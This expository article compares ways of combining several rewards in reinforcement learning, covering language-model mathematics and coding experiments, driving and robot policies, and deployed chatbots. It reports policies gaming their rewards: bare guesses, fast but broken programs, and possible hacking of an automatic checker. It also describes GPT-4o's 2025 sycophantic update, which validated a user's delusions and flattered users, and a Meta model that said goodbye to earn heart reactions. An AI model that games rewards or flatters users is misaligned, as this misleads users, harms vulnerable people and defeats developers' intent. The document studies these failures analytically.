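The incentive to be that brief probably comes from the 3,000-token cut-off, not directly from the length reward, which is the same for 100 tokens as for 2,500. A response that reaches the cut-off usually has no finished answer block, so it loses all three rewards. Suppose a worked solution is right 80% of the time if it finishes, and a quick guess always finishes but is right 5% of the time. The guess earns 2.05 on average, and the worked solution earns 2.8 times its chance of finishing, so guessing earns more whenever that chance is below 73%. On AIME, a hard competition exam, at least 74% of the untrained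 model's responses ran past 2,800 tokens.

Yuan and colleagues replace the fixed weights with weights that change during training. With their settings for mathematics, and leaving out a tiny constant, the weight of reward $i$ is proportional to

$$\underbrace{\operatorname{sp}\big(5(\bar\mu-\mu_i)\big)}_{\text{lagging}}\;\times\;\underbrace{\big(1+\sigma_i/\mu_i\big)}_{\text{unstable}}\;\times\;\underbrace{\operatorname{sp}\big(-5\Delta_i\big)}_{\text{not improving}}, \qquad \operatorname{sp}(z)=\log(1+e^z)$$

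where $\mu_i$ is the running average of the reward, $\bar\mu$ is the mean of those averages, $\sigma_i$ is the reward's standard deviation and $\Delta_i$ is its latest change. The method then scales the weights to average 1.

Suppose every reward is either 0 or 1, accuracy averages 0.3, format and length both average 0.9, and none of these averages is changing. The weights are then 2.60 for accuracy and 0.20 for each of the others. A wrong answer with perfect format and length scores 0.40, and a correct answer that fails on both scores 2.60. With equal weights, the wrong answer would score twice as much as the correct one.

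The table gives percentages averaged over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Model and weights | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, before training | 8.5 | 19.9 | 68.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, equal weights | 15.9 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
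| DeepSeek-Math-7B, adaptive weights | 18.6 | 97.2 | 97.1 |

Equal weights lowered the Qwen model's accuracy by 18 points but nearly doubled the DeepSeek model's, so adding sound rewards does not always reduce accuracy. The adaptive weights gave the best accuracy on both models. On Qwen, however, they lowered the format score by 24 points, and on AIME only 43% of responses had the right format, compared with 93% under equal weights. A team that values the three properties equally should prefer the policy trained with equal weights, which has the higher average (75.4 to 66.8).

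The advantage of the adaptive weights is also less certain than it appears in the table. The results come from single runs, and no run was trained on accuracy alone, so we can't tell how much the two extra rewards reduced accuracy. Across the 12 settings the researchers tried on Qwen, accuracy ranged from 54.5% to the 60.7% in the table, and two settings ended below the untrained model. The training algorithm also mattered. With PPO instead of GRPO, equal weights lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, although that policy also learned much less of the required format.

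### Credit for brevity only when the answer is right

Li and colleagues' theorem, described earlier, predicts that a policy trained on an equal sum will drift towards the easier reward. In their experiments, published in October 2026, the easier reward was 1 for any answer shorter than 200 tokens. They compared simple addition with a gated reward:

$$R = R_{\text{correct}}\cdot\frac{1+R_{\text{short}}}{2}$$

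A wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a short correct answer earns 1. These are the results for Qwen3-4B. Pass@4 is the share of problems for which at least one of four sampled answers is correct.

| Reward | pass@4 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 |
| Correctness plus brevity, equal weights | 0.220 | 9 |
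| Correctness plus brevity, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 |
| Gated | 0.581 | 175 |

Adding the rewards together made the policy stop working through problems and write only a final number. It still beat the untrained model, because Li and colleagues capped responses at 512 tokens and the untrained model usually reached the cap. A model trained on correctness alone is therefore the fairer baseline. Compared with that baseline, gating lowered pass@4 by about 5 points and shortened answers by 44%.

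The researchers tested lower auxiliary weights more thoroughly with a deliberately bad reward, given for any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the correct answers are negative. On Qwen3-1.7B, they tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with almost all answers negative and a correctness score of 0.02 to 0.03, compared with 0.31 for gating. On Qwen3-4B, however, the run with a weight of 0.1 did not collapse and had a pass@4 of 0.616, so a weight that is safe on one model may not be safe on another.

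A KL penalty didn't solve the problem at either of the two strengths tested. At $\beta = 0.01$, the policy trained on correctness plus brevity still collapsed. At $\beta = 1$, it hardly learned, reaching at most 24% of the correctness score of a policy trained on correctness alone. A value between the two might do better.

One failure involved an adjustable multiplier that raised the weight on brevity only while fewer than half of the answers were short. Once most answers were short, the multiplier fell to zero within about 20 steps, and training continued on correctness alone. By then the policy almost never produced a worked solution, so the correctness reward had almost nothing to reinforce. The policy did not recover, and its pass@4 ended at 0.222. Correcting the weights after a policy has collapsed may therefore not restore it.

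Li and colleagues choose the main reward using short runs that each train on a single reward, and they chose correctness every time. After 300 steps, the auxiliary rewards had moved the two Qwen models 2.8 to 23 times as far from their starting points as correctness had, measured by KL divergence per token.

### Normalising each reward separately

Two methods from 2026, MO-GRPO and GDPO, are meant to keep one reward from dominating another. GRPO normalises the sum of the rewards within each group. MO-GRPO normalises each reward separately and then adds the results. GDPO does the same but also normalises the sum. With either method, multiplying one reward by a hundred doesn't change the result.

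Suppose a group of eight responses contains one that is correct but long, six that are short but wrong, and one that is neither short nor correct. The advantages are:

| Response | GRPO on the sum | MO-GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long (1) | 0.38 | 0.91 | 1.10 |
| Wrong, short (6) | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Wrong, long (1) | −2.65 | −2.11 | −2.54 |

GRPO treats the correct answer and the short guesses alike because each earns one reward. Separate normalisation favours whichever reward is rare, which in this group is the one for correctness. If the group had six correct long answers and one short guess, MO-GRPO would give the guess 0.91 and each correct answer 0.20. If no answer in the group is correct, brevity alone determines the update under both methods.

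The measured results are mixed. In Li and colleagues' brevity experiment on Qwen3-4B, MO-GRPO collapsed as addition did, with a pass@4 of 0.217. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, GDPO with equal weights had an accuracy of 52.5%, above GRPO's 37.5% but below the untrained model's 55.9%. Adaptive weights raised GDPO's accuracy to 57.2%.

### Mixing policies instead of rewards

PRISM, a method from Liang and colleagues, avoids summing the rewards by mixing a policy for each reward with one trained on failures. All the policies share one network, and a short learned prefix selects which policy the network acts as. Training the failure policy updates only its prefix, so the shared network doesn't learn from bad answers.

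The PRISM paper trained three small models on science questions with rewards for accuracy and format. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B gave a correct answer in the correct format 28.3% of the time when trained with PRISM, and 9.6% of the time with the best rival method. On Qwen2.5-3B, PRISM's lead was about one point (28.6% to 27.5%). For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the paper reports an overall lead of 8.0 points, but one of the averages behind it doesn't match the scores it summarises. Recalculated from those scores, the lead is about 2.6 points.

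PRISM seems to cope well with extra rewards. On a test of calling software tools, its accuracy hardly changed as the number of rewards rose from one to three, while GDPO's clearly dropped. PRISM requires more computation, since every token needs a pass through the network for each policy. It also did not always protect the main task. On GPQA, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B fell from 33.9% to 31.9% with PRISM, and to 29.9% when the rewards were added together.

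### Beyond short mathematical answers

Solutions to mathematics problems with a single final answer are unusually easy to fake, because a bare number can look like a finished solution. Tight response limits increase the incentive to fake one, since a careful attempt may reach the limit before it is complete. The harmful rewards in Li and colleagues' experiments were also artificial, and the researchers chose some of them because no good answer could earn a reward.

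Their programming experiments suggest that the problem is wider. The main reward required a program to pass every test, and the auxiliary reward required it to run in under 60 milliseconds. For Qwen3-4B, adding the two rewards lowered pass@4 from 0.459 before training to 0.350, because the policy wrote fast programs that didn't work. Gating reached 0.595, matching training on correctness alone, and produced slightly faster programs. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a limit of 4,096 tokens, still collapsed when the researchers rewarded negative answers.

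Results on other tasks are less uniform. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions from retrieved passages, weighting correctness and citation quality equally. Correctness rose from 45.8% to 60.0% on one dataset, ASQA, but fell from 21.7% to 14.8% on another, ELI5. In one failure, the policy cited the passage containing the requested name but never gave the name. Adaptive weights raised the ELI5 score to 65.3%, a surprisingly large gain for a single run tested on 200 questions. On the same questions, Qwen3-4B improved only from 18.0% to 23.5%. The score comes from the same kind of automatic check that supplied the training reward, so part of the gain could be reward hacking.

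In some settings, simply adding the rewards together works well. Liang and colleagues added accuracy and format rewards, which raised Qwen2.5-3B's share of correct, well-formatted answers on ScienceQA from 36.7% to 83.6%. Formatting a multiple-choice answer correctly is easy and doesn't interfere with solving the problem. Yuan and colleagues trained on learned scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together. Equal weights improved all three, and adaptive weights added less than a point to the average. However, the same reward model scored both the training and the test answers, so this experiment could not have detected the kind of over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

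Gating is hardest to apply to open-ended tasks because it needs one requirement that clearly comes first and a reliable way to check it. Li and colleagues leave open what to do when several aims matter equally, as helpfulness and harmlessness may for an assistant. If a learned reward model does the checking, the gate is only as reliable as that model, and a policy that learns to exploit the model's errors receives the auxiliary reward as well.

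## Driving and robot policies trained on combined losses

The language-model experiments described so far mostly scored one complete response at a time. A car or a robot acts many times before anyone can judge the outcome, and each action changes what its sensors show next. Imitation is less reliable in this setting, so developers have combined it with collision penalties, reinforcement learning and preferences.

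### Why copying drivers falls short

If a cloned policy makes a mistake on one step in a thousand, and each mistake leaves it off course until the end of a 100-step drive, it spends an average of about 5 steps per drive off course. If it recovered after a single step, the average would be 0.1 steps. But the demonstrations it learns from contain few examples of recovery, because good drivers seldom drift out of their lane.

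Recorded driving also contains few collisions, and the imitation loss doesn't measure how close an action comes to causing one. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of emergency braking. If the recorded driver stops one metre behind the car in front, a plan that stops two metres earlier has the same squared error as one that stops two metres later, but the later one ends in a collision.

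Some demonstrations are bad. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, includes a driver in Singapore on the wrong side of the road and one in Las Vegas who turns left against the lights. In another dataset, nuScenes, 73.9% of the scenes show a car going straight, so a policy trained on it has few examples of anything else to learn from.

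### Penalties beside the imitation loss

Waymo's *ChauffeurNet*, which Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale published in 2018, was an early attempt to combine imitation with other losses. The researchers found that cloning alone was not enough, even with 30 million examples of human driving. They altered recorded paths to create situations such as collisions and leaving the road, and added losses that penalised those outcomes. Ordinary recordings rarely come near a collision, so without the altered paths the new losses would have had little to penalise.

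Racing is a harder test, because the car drives near the limit of its grip and a small error in a fast corner can put it into the wall. In *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025) trained a simulated car to minimise

$$\lVert a_\theta - a_E \rVert^2 \;-\; \lambda \log p_{\text{safe}}$$

where $a_\theta$ is the policy's action, $a_E$ is the expert's, and $p_{\text{safe}}$ is the estimated probability that the car can still finish from wherever the action takes it. One network predicts where an action leads, and a separate classifier estimates the probability. The classifier learns from successful and failed laps. Every position on a successful lap counts as safe. A position on a failed lap counts as unsafe unless it lies among nearby positions from successful laps, since a car that crashed in the last corner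 may have driven the rest of the lap well.

With $\lambda = 1$, an action that leaves a 90% chance of finishing adds 0.11 to the loss, and one that leaves a 10% chance adds 2.3. An error towards the wall therefore increases the loss more than an equal error towards the middle of the track.

With only a camera image and the car's velocity as input, the policy trained with both cloning and the penalty completed 50 laps in a row, the most the test allowed, within 80 rounds of training, while cloning alone never produced more than ten. Both methods also used situations the learner had reached, labelled with the expert's action, so a lack of recovery examples doesn't explain the gap. The policy trained with the penalty was slower than the expert, at 5.67 seconds a lap to 4.81, and its results varied so much during training that Cao and colleagues recommend stopping when performance peaks. At a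 cautious 1 metre per second, both methods reached 50 laps, and adding the penalty only reduced the training needed.

Patapati and Srinivasan (2025) used much smaller penalties for NovaDrive, a driving policy built on an 11-billion-parameter vision-language model, which they describe in *Early Goal-Guided Multi-Scale Fusion for Real-Time Vision–Language Driving*. Its loss is

$$\lVert(\text{steering, speed}) - (\text{steering, speed})_E\rVert^2 + 0.1\,L_{\text{smooth}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{coll}}$$

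where the subscript $E$ marks the recorded driver's values. $L_{\text{smooth}}$ charges for abrupt changes, and $L_{\text{coll}}$ charges for an action that would cause a collision within a second. If a predicted collision counts as 1, it adds 0.05 to the loss, as much as a speed error of 0.22 on the policy's normalised scale. If the recorded speed were 0.8 and only a speed of 0.5 would avoid a collision, the loss would be lower for colliding. This conflict should be rare, because recorded drivers seldom crash, and the term matters mainly when the policy's own action is worse than the recorded one.

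NovaDrive collided or broke a traffic rule in 1.2% of test episodes, compared with 2.6% for the previous best system. Patapati and Srinivasan did not try removing the collision term, so the experiments don't show whether it helped. NovaDrive's separate monitor, which checks each planned movement for collisions, could account for part of the improvement. Removing the smoothness term lowered the success rate only from 84% to 83% but cut a measure of route efficiency from 0.66 to 0.59.

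### Reinforcement learning beside imitation

A penalty on the next second of driving can't teach a policy to avoid dangers that take longer to develop. With reinforcement learning, the policy drives in a simulator and learns from everything that follows an action. Waymo researchers combined this with imitation in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022). They added a weighted imitation term to the expected future reward, which was based on simple rewards for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. They used more than 100,000 miles of recorded city driving and grouped the test scenarios by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in easy scenarios that the recordings covered. Adding reinforcement learning cut failures by more than 38% in the hardest scenarios.

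*Apollo World* (2026), a November report from Baidu's World Model Team, uses the same combination to create simulated traffic for testing robotaxis. The policy controls the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around the robotaxi, while separate software drives the robotaxi. The team first trains the policy by cloning recorded traffic. Next, the team runs the policy on its own predictions for several steps and penalises distance from the recorded path, so that the policy learns from situations its own errors created. Finally, the team trains the policy with PPO and collision penalties. This last stage keeps an imitation loss on actions (weight 0.5), an imitation loss on simulated paths (0.1) and a KL penalty (0.3).

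| After each stage | Cloning | Training on own predictions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from recorded path | 0.79 m | 0.74 m | 0.78 m |
| Collision rate | 1.60% | 1.51% | 0.60% |
| Rate of collisions with the robotaxi | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.07% |
| Goal reached | 77.3% | 81.4% | 83.4% |

Training the policy on its own predictions brought it closer to the recorded paths but barely changed the collision rate, which suggests that drift and collisions need separate remedies. Reinforcement learning cut collisions by 60% but moved the simulated traffic 4 centimetres further from the recordings on average. Choosing between these policies by imitation error alone would have meant picking the one with more than twice as many collisions. The table doesn't show what the imitation terms contributed to the last stage, because every version of that stage included them.

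### Preferences derived from a simulator

A preference can come from a program instead of a person. Shang and colleagues get theirs from the NAVSIM simulator. For each recorded scene, their policy chooses a four-second plan from 8,192 candidates. The simulator moves the car along the plan while the other traffic follows its recording, and then calculates

$$\text{score} = \text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

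NC measures whether the car avoids causing a collision, and DAC measures whether it stays where cars may drive. EP measures progress, TTC measures whether the time to collision stays safe, and C measures comfort. Each score lies between 0 and 1, and papers report them out of 100. NC and DAC multiply everything else, so a plan that scores zero on either one scores zero overall.

Training first pulls the policy towards a target in which each plan's probability is proportional to its simulator score times its closeness to the human's path raised to the power 0.1. A plan that is 100 times as close by this measure is only 1.6 times as likely, so the simulator score usually matters more. The policy is then trained with DPO on plans chosen from 1,024 samples. The preferred plan is the one with the highest target probability. The rejected plan is the one closest to the human's path among those that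 score below 0.3, which focuses the training on plans that look human but are dangerous.

| Training signal | Avoids causing collisions | Stays on the road | Progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| Simulator score only | 95.3 | 97.3 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 | 88.8 |
| Both, then preferences | 98.5 | 98.1 | 84.3 | 90.0 |

The policy trained only on the simulator score caused more collisions than the one trained only on imitation, although the score penalises collisions heavily. The network has to predict from camera and lidar data which plans will score well, and closeness to human driving seems to help where those predictions are poor. If optimisation were perfect, no other signal could beat training on the test score itself. The choice of rejected plans also mattered, since the preference stage gained 0.5 points instead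 of 1.2 when Shang and colleagues simply rejected the worst plan.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) do without pairs in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*. They calculate a reward for each plan,

$$R = 0.1\log S_{\text{im}} + 0.5\log \text{NC} + 0.5\log \text{DAC} + 1.0\log\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

where $S_{\text{im}}$ is closeness to the human's path. Among the quarter of plans closest to that path, those with a reward above −0.6 count as desirable and those below −1.0 as undesirable. Training raises the probability of the desirable plans relative to the reference policy and lowers that of the undesirable ones, with the plans in between as the baseline. The logarithms mean that progress and comfort can't make up for a collision score near zero.

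This fine-tuning raised the overall score from 88.3 to 89.6. How much the preferences contributed is unclear, because every fine-tuned version also trained directly on the simulator's scores or on $R$.

The table lists the weights in these recipes. Weights in different rows are not comparable because they multiply terms with different scales, which may be squared errors, logarithms or penalties for an event.

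| Recipe | Imitation | Safety | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, racing car | 1 | 1 or 10, on the estimated chance of finishing | none |
| Patapati and Srinivasan, road car | 1 | 0.05, collision | 0.1, smoothness |
| *Apollo World*, simulated traffic | 0.5, actions; 0.1, simulated paths | 10, collision; 10, crossing a hard boundary; 2, too little clearance | 0.3, KL; 1, sideways deviation; 0.2, distance from recorded path; 0.15, driving too slowly |
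| Shang and colleagues, road car | 0.1 | 1, whole simulator score | DPO stage |
| Chen and colleagues, road car | 0.1 | 0.5, collision; 0.5, staying on the road | 1, progress, time to collision and comfort; preference loss |

Apollo World uses more imitation than its first column shows. Its penalties for sideways deviation, distance and slow driving all compare the simulated traffic with the recording, so imitation is part of both the loss and the reward.

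### Training imitation and reinforcement in parallel

Lian and colleagues argue against training one network on both imitation and reinforcement learning. They say that reinforcement learning after imitation can make a policy drift away from what it learned, and that the starting policy limits how far it can improve. Alternating between the two objectives can leave the network stuck between conflicting updates.

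PaIR-Drive trains two networks. The first imitates the human's path. The second learns changes to that path, such as moving left or slowing down, and GRPO rewards the changes that improve the simulator score. When the system drives, the second network adjusts the path that the imitation network proposes, and a learned scorer picks the final plan. Nobody has to choose a weight between the two objectives, and a team can replace the imitation network without retraining the second network.

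Starting from the same imitation policy, which scored 84.0, sequential training reached 87.9 and parallel training reached 89.7. This comparison favours the parallel system because only it has the extra scorer. On a stronger imitation policy, the scorer alone raised the result from 88.1 to 90.2 and the full system reached 91.2, so parallel training may be worth about one point by itself. Lian and colleagues give 94.0 for the full system when they discuss the scorer, but that figure matches their result for the best of six plans.

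The system also drove less smoothly, with comfort falling from 100 to 93.1 on the first policy, while sequential training kept it at 100. But PaIR-Drive can improve on poor demonstrations. When it was given human paths from scenes where people had driven badly, the average score on a newer version of the benchmark rose from 50.0 to 60.8, mostly through better lane keeping and fewer red-light violations.

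### Corrections from a robot's operator

Robot operators can supply preferences while they work. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the operator of a robot arm a headset that shows where the gripper is about to go. If the planned movement looks wrong, the operator takes over. The policy keeps producing plans in the meantime, and the system pairs each rejected plan $A^-$ with the movement $A^+$ that the robot made from the same position. Training then minimises

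$$L_{\text{BC}} + w\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(A^-)-\ell(A^+)]\big)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the policy's imitation loss on a movement, $w$ is the weight of the preference loss, and $L_{\text{BC}}$ uses the original demonstrations to prevent forgetting.

The researchers compared this loss with cloning the corrections. They also tested both late corrections, made after the operator saw the robot go wrong, and early ones, made with the help of the headset. The table gives the percentage of 25 attempts that succeeded after five episodes of corrections. The mixed data combined three episodes of late corrections with two of early ones.

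| Corrections and training | Pick up banana | Fold towel | Cook carrot | Put lemon in drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 36 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| Late, cloning | 56 | 48 | 24 | 20 |
| Late, preferences | 48 | 36 | 24 | 16 |
| Early, cloning | 56 | 40 | 28 | 36 |
| Early, preferences | 56 | 68 | 52 | 40 |
| Mixed, cloning | 60 | 52 | 36 | 60 |
| Mixed, preferences | 16 | 20 | 0 | 12 |

With early corrections, the preference loss raised the average success rate from 40% to 54%. With late corrections it did slightly worse than cloning, and with mixed corrections its success rate fell to 12%, while cloning reached 52%. Its best result was therefore only two points above the best cloning result, and it was far more sensitive to the data. Chance can move a single entry by about 10 points, which is too little to explain the collapse on mixed data. One possible cause is that this loss,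 like DPO as described earlier, can make both movements less likely during training.

Policies cloned from late corrections made recovery movements even when nothing was wrong, because late corrections begin after something has gone wrong and include the movements that fix it. Across 120 successful episodes, these policies made 214 unnecessary recovery movements, compared with 21 for policies cloned from early corrections.

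### How many crashes a reward allows

Any reward function that rewards progress and penalizes collisions implies how many crashes a given amount of progress offsets. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) calculated that number for published driving rewards. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten in detail, contacting the researchers for information that the papers left out.

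"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" examines the reward functions in ten papers on reinforcement learning for driving. It first compares the total reward for a car that stays parked with the total for one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nine of the papers gave enough detail to calculate both totals, and in seven of those nine, the car that crashed received the higher total.

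The next test adds a trip that succeeds. If $G$ is the total reward for a trip, there is some probability of success $p$ at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

At that point the car completes $p/(1-p)$ successful trips for every crash. Since the crash happens halfway, the car covers $\tfrac{p}{1-p}+0.5$ route lengths per crash.

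Suppose, with invented numbers, that a route is 10 kilometres long, each kilometre earns 1 point and a crash loses 100. A successful trip scores 10, staying parked 0 and a crash $5 - 100 = -95$. The equation gives $p/(1-p) = 95/10 = 9.5$, so the car covers $(9.5 + 0.5)\times 10 = 100$ kilometres per crash. Any policy that crashes less often than that scores better than a parked car. With this kind of reward, the distance always equals the crash penalty divided by the reward per kilometre, so at 1 point per kilometre, a designer who wants at least a million kilometres between crashes needs a penalty of a million points. A bonus for arriving lets the car crash more often and still outscore a parked one. With 90 extra points for reaching the destination, the distance drops from 100 kilometres to 14.5.

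Knox and colleagues compared their results with crash rates for American drivers. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The strictest would approve a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for such drivers. The estimate assumes that drink multiplies the risk by 37, so this is about 74,000 times the crash rate for drivers of that age in general. (One of the nine was designed for a racing game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world standards shouldn't apply to it.)

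These figures are not estimates of how often the trained cars would crash. A car that can avoid a collision without losing reward elsewhere earns more by avoiding it, however small the penalty. The penalty's weight matters when driving safely reduces progress, as when a car has to slow down or wait, and in those cases these rewards allowed far too much risk.

The way teams chose their weights helps explain this. All eight teams that described their process adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car behaved satisfactorily. The search over 50 weightings on a simulated highway, described earlier, was a more systematic version of this. Weights chosen this way suit the algorithm, training length and situations the team tested them with, but may not suit others.

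In at least 13 of the 19 papers, Knox and colleagues also found rewards for habits that usually go with good driving, instead of for the results the designers wanted. One reward penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Another rewarded a racing car for staying near the centre of the track, which its designers acknowledged kept it off the fastest line.

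One practical argument for small collision penalties is that a policy crashes so often early in training that a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that a team can start from a policy that already drives well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves. Imitation is an obvious way to get a policy that already drives well, and it makes a realistic penalty easier to use from the start.

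### What simulator scores leave out

The NAVSIM score passes the parked-car test. A collision score of zero makes the whole score zero, while a car that safely stands still loses only the progress points and scores $7/12 \approx 0.58$. The second test is less reassuring. Suppose driving on would score a perfect 1 unless the car crashed. It would then have a higher expected score than standing still for any crash probability below $5/12$, or 42%, in a four-second scene.

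Chen and colleagues use an even more lenient reward, which halves the weight on collisions. Suppose that NC is the predicted probability of avoiding a collision and every other score is perfect. Driving on and standing still then score equally when $0.5\log \text{NC} = \log(7/12)$, which gives NC = 0.34, a 66% chance of a crash. If the time-to-collision score falls along with NC, they score equally at an NC of about 0.53. These figures are calculated from the formula, not observed in driving, and a planner will usually have a safer option than either. But they show that taking logarithms protects against near-certain collisions much better than against likely ones.

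The original NAVSIM score also has no terms for obeying traffic lights, driving in the right direction or keeping to a lane, so a car can run a red light without losing points. A newer version adds all three. The original score does include comfort, but nearly every method gets full marks for it. On Bench2Drive, a benchmark in which the car drives short routes and its actions affect what happens next, the policy trained by Shang and colleagues scored 26.8 for comfort, compared with 46.0 for VAD, a policy trained by imitation.

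In NAVSIM, other traffic moves as recorded, whatever the car does. When Baidu's team tested its robotaxi software in ordinary scenes, 7.7% of them ended in a collision if the traffic was recorded, compared with 1.1% if it reacted. But simulated drivers can also be too accommodating. In crowded scenes, the rate of collisions with the robotaxi ranged from 2.1% with the most cautious traffic to 15.6% with the most aggressive, so the measured crash rate depends heavily on the team's assumptions about how other people drive.

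## Reports from deployed models and from training practice

Developers rarely publish the reward weights of commercial models. Most public information about these rewards comes from a few technical reports and from accounts that companies write after something goes wrong. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples from users. In one, ChatGPT said it was proud of a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the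 walls.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly, so the new reward probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

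Offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small random group of users tried the new version. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, cites four employees who said that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour discourage sycophancy, but the company had no pre-launch test for it. OpenAI launched the update because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

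By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the restored version had sycophancy problems too, so the old mix of rewards had apparently only partly prevented the behaviour.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to block a launch over personality problems even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not promise in either account to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

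### How a new reward dilutes an old one

A reward can lose influence even if nobody lowers its weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward scores a frank answer 0.20 higher than a flattering one. After weighting, a new reward from user ratings favours the flattering answer by 0.12, and a second new signal favours it by 0.10. The reference policy gives the two answers equally often, and the KL weight $\beta$ is 0.05. The formula for the best policy then gives these results:

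| Rewards in the sum | Frank answer's lead | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 0.20 | 2% |
| Primary and user ratings | 0.08 | 17% |
| Primary and second signal | 0.10 | 12% |
| All three | −0.02 | 60% |

The primary reward has the same weight in every row. The two additions raise the share of flattering answers by 15 and 10 percentage points when used separately, and by 58 when used together. A team that tested each addition alone would have seen two moderate changes, and might have missed both if it didn't measure flattery.

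Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the summed reward, adding a new reward can also weaken an existing one, even if the new one has no bias towards flattery. Suppose the primary reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the new one, which is unrelated to it, has 1.2. The sum then has a standard deviation of 1.3. An answer that is 0.5 above average on the primary reward used to gain an advantage of 1 from it, and now gains 0.38.

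OpenAI's account has too little detail to check whether either mechanism was at work. The company published no weights, did not name its training algorithm, and reported no ablations, which are runs that leave out one change at a time. Other changes may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Georgetown Law's brief quotes an OpenAI model designer who said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects, which is another possible cause. The brief concludes that OpenAI weighted user satisfaction more heavily, but the company mentioned only a new signal. As of July 2025, OpenAI had given no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outside verification.

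### User reactions as a reward, with published weights

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) published the kind of comparison that OpenAI's account lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a message with a heart, which happens for only about one message in a thousand. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, varying only the weight on predicted hearts and keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

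| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. With a weight of 0.3 on hearts, the model sometimes said goodbye at every turn. Han and colleagues found no visible reward hacking at 0.1, but in one of their sample replies from that version, the model answers a greeting with a farewell. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

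Because only one weight changed, the hearts reward clearly caused these effects. Helpfulness kept its weight of 0.7, but its share of the total fell from 70% to 54%. Unlike in the examples above, each reward scored its own set of prompts, so training to earn hearts took the place of training to be helpful. The paper's introduction describes gains of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which fits the 0.1 version much better than the 0.3 version. The helpfulness figures come from a learned score whose zero point may be arbitrary, so they show the direction of the change better than its size.

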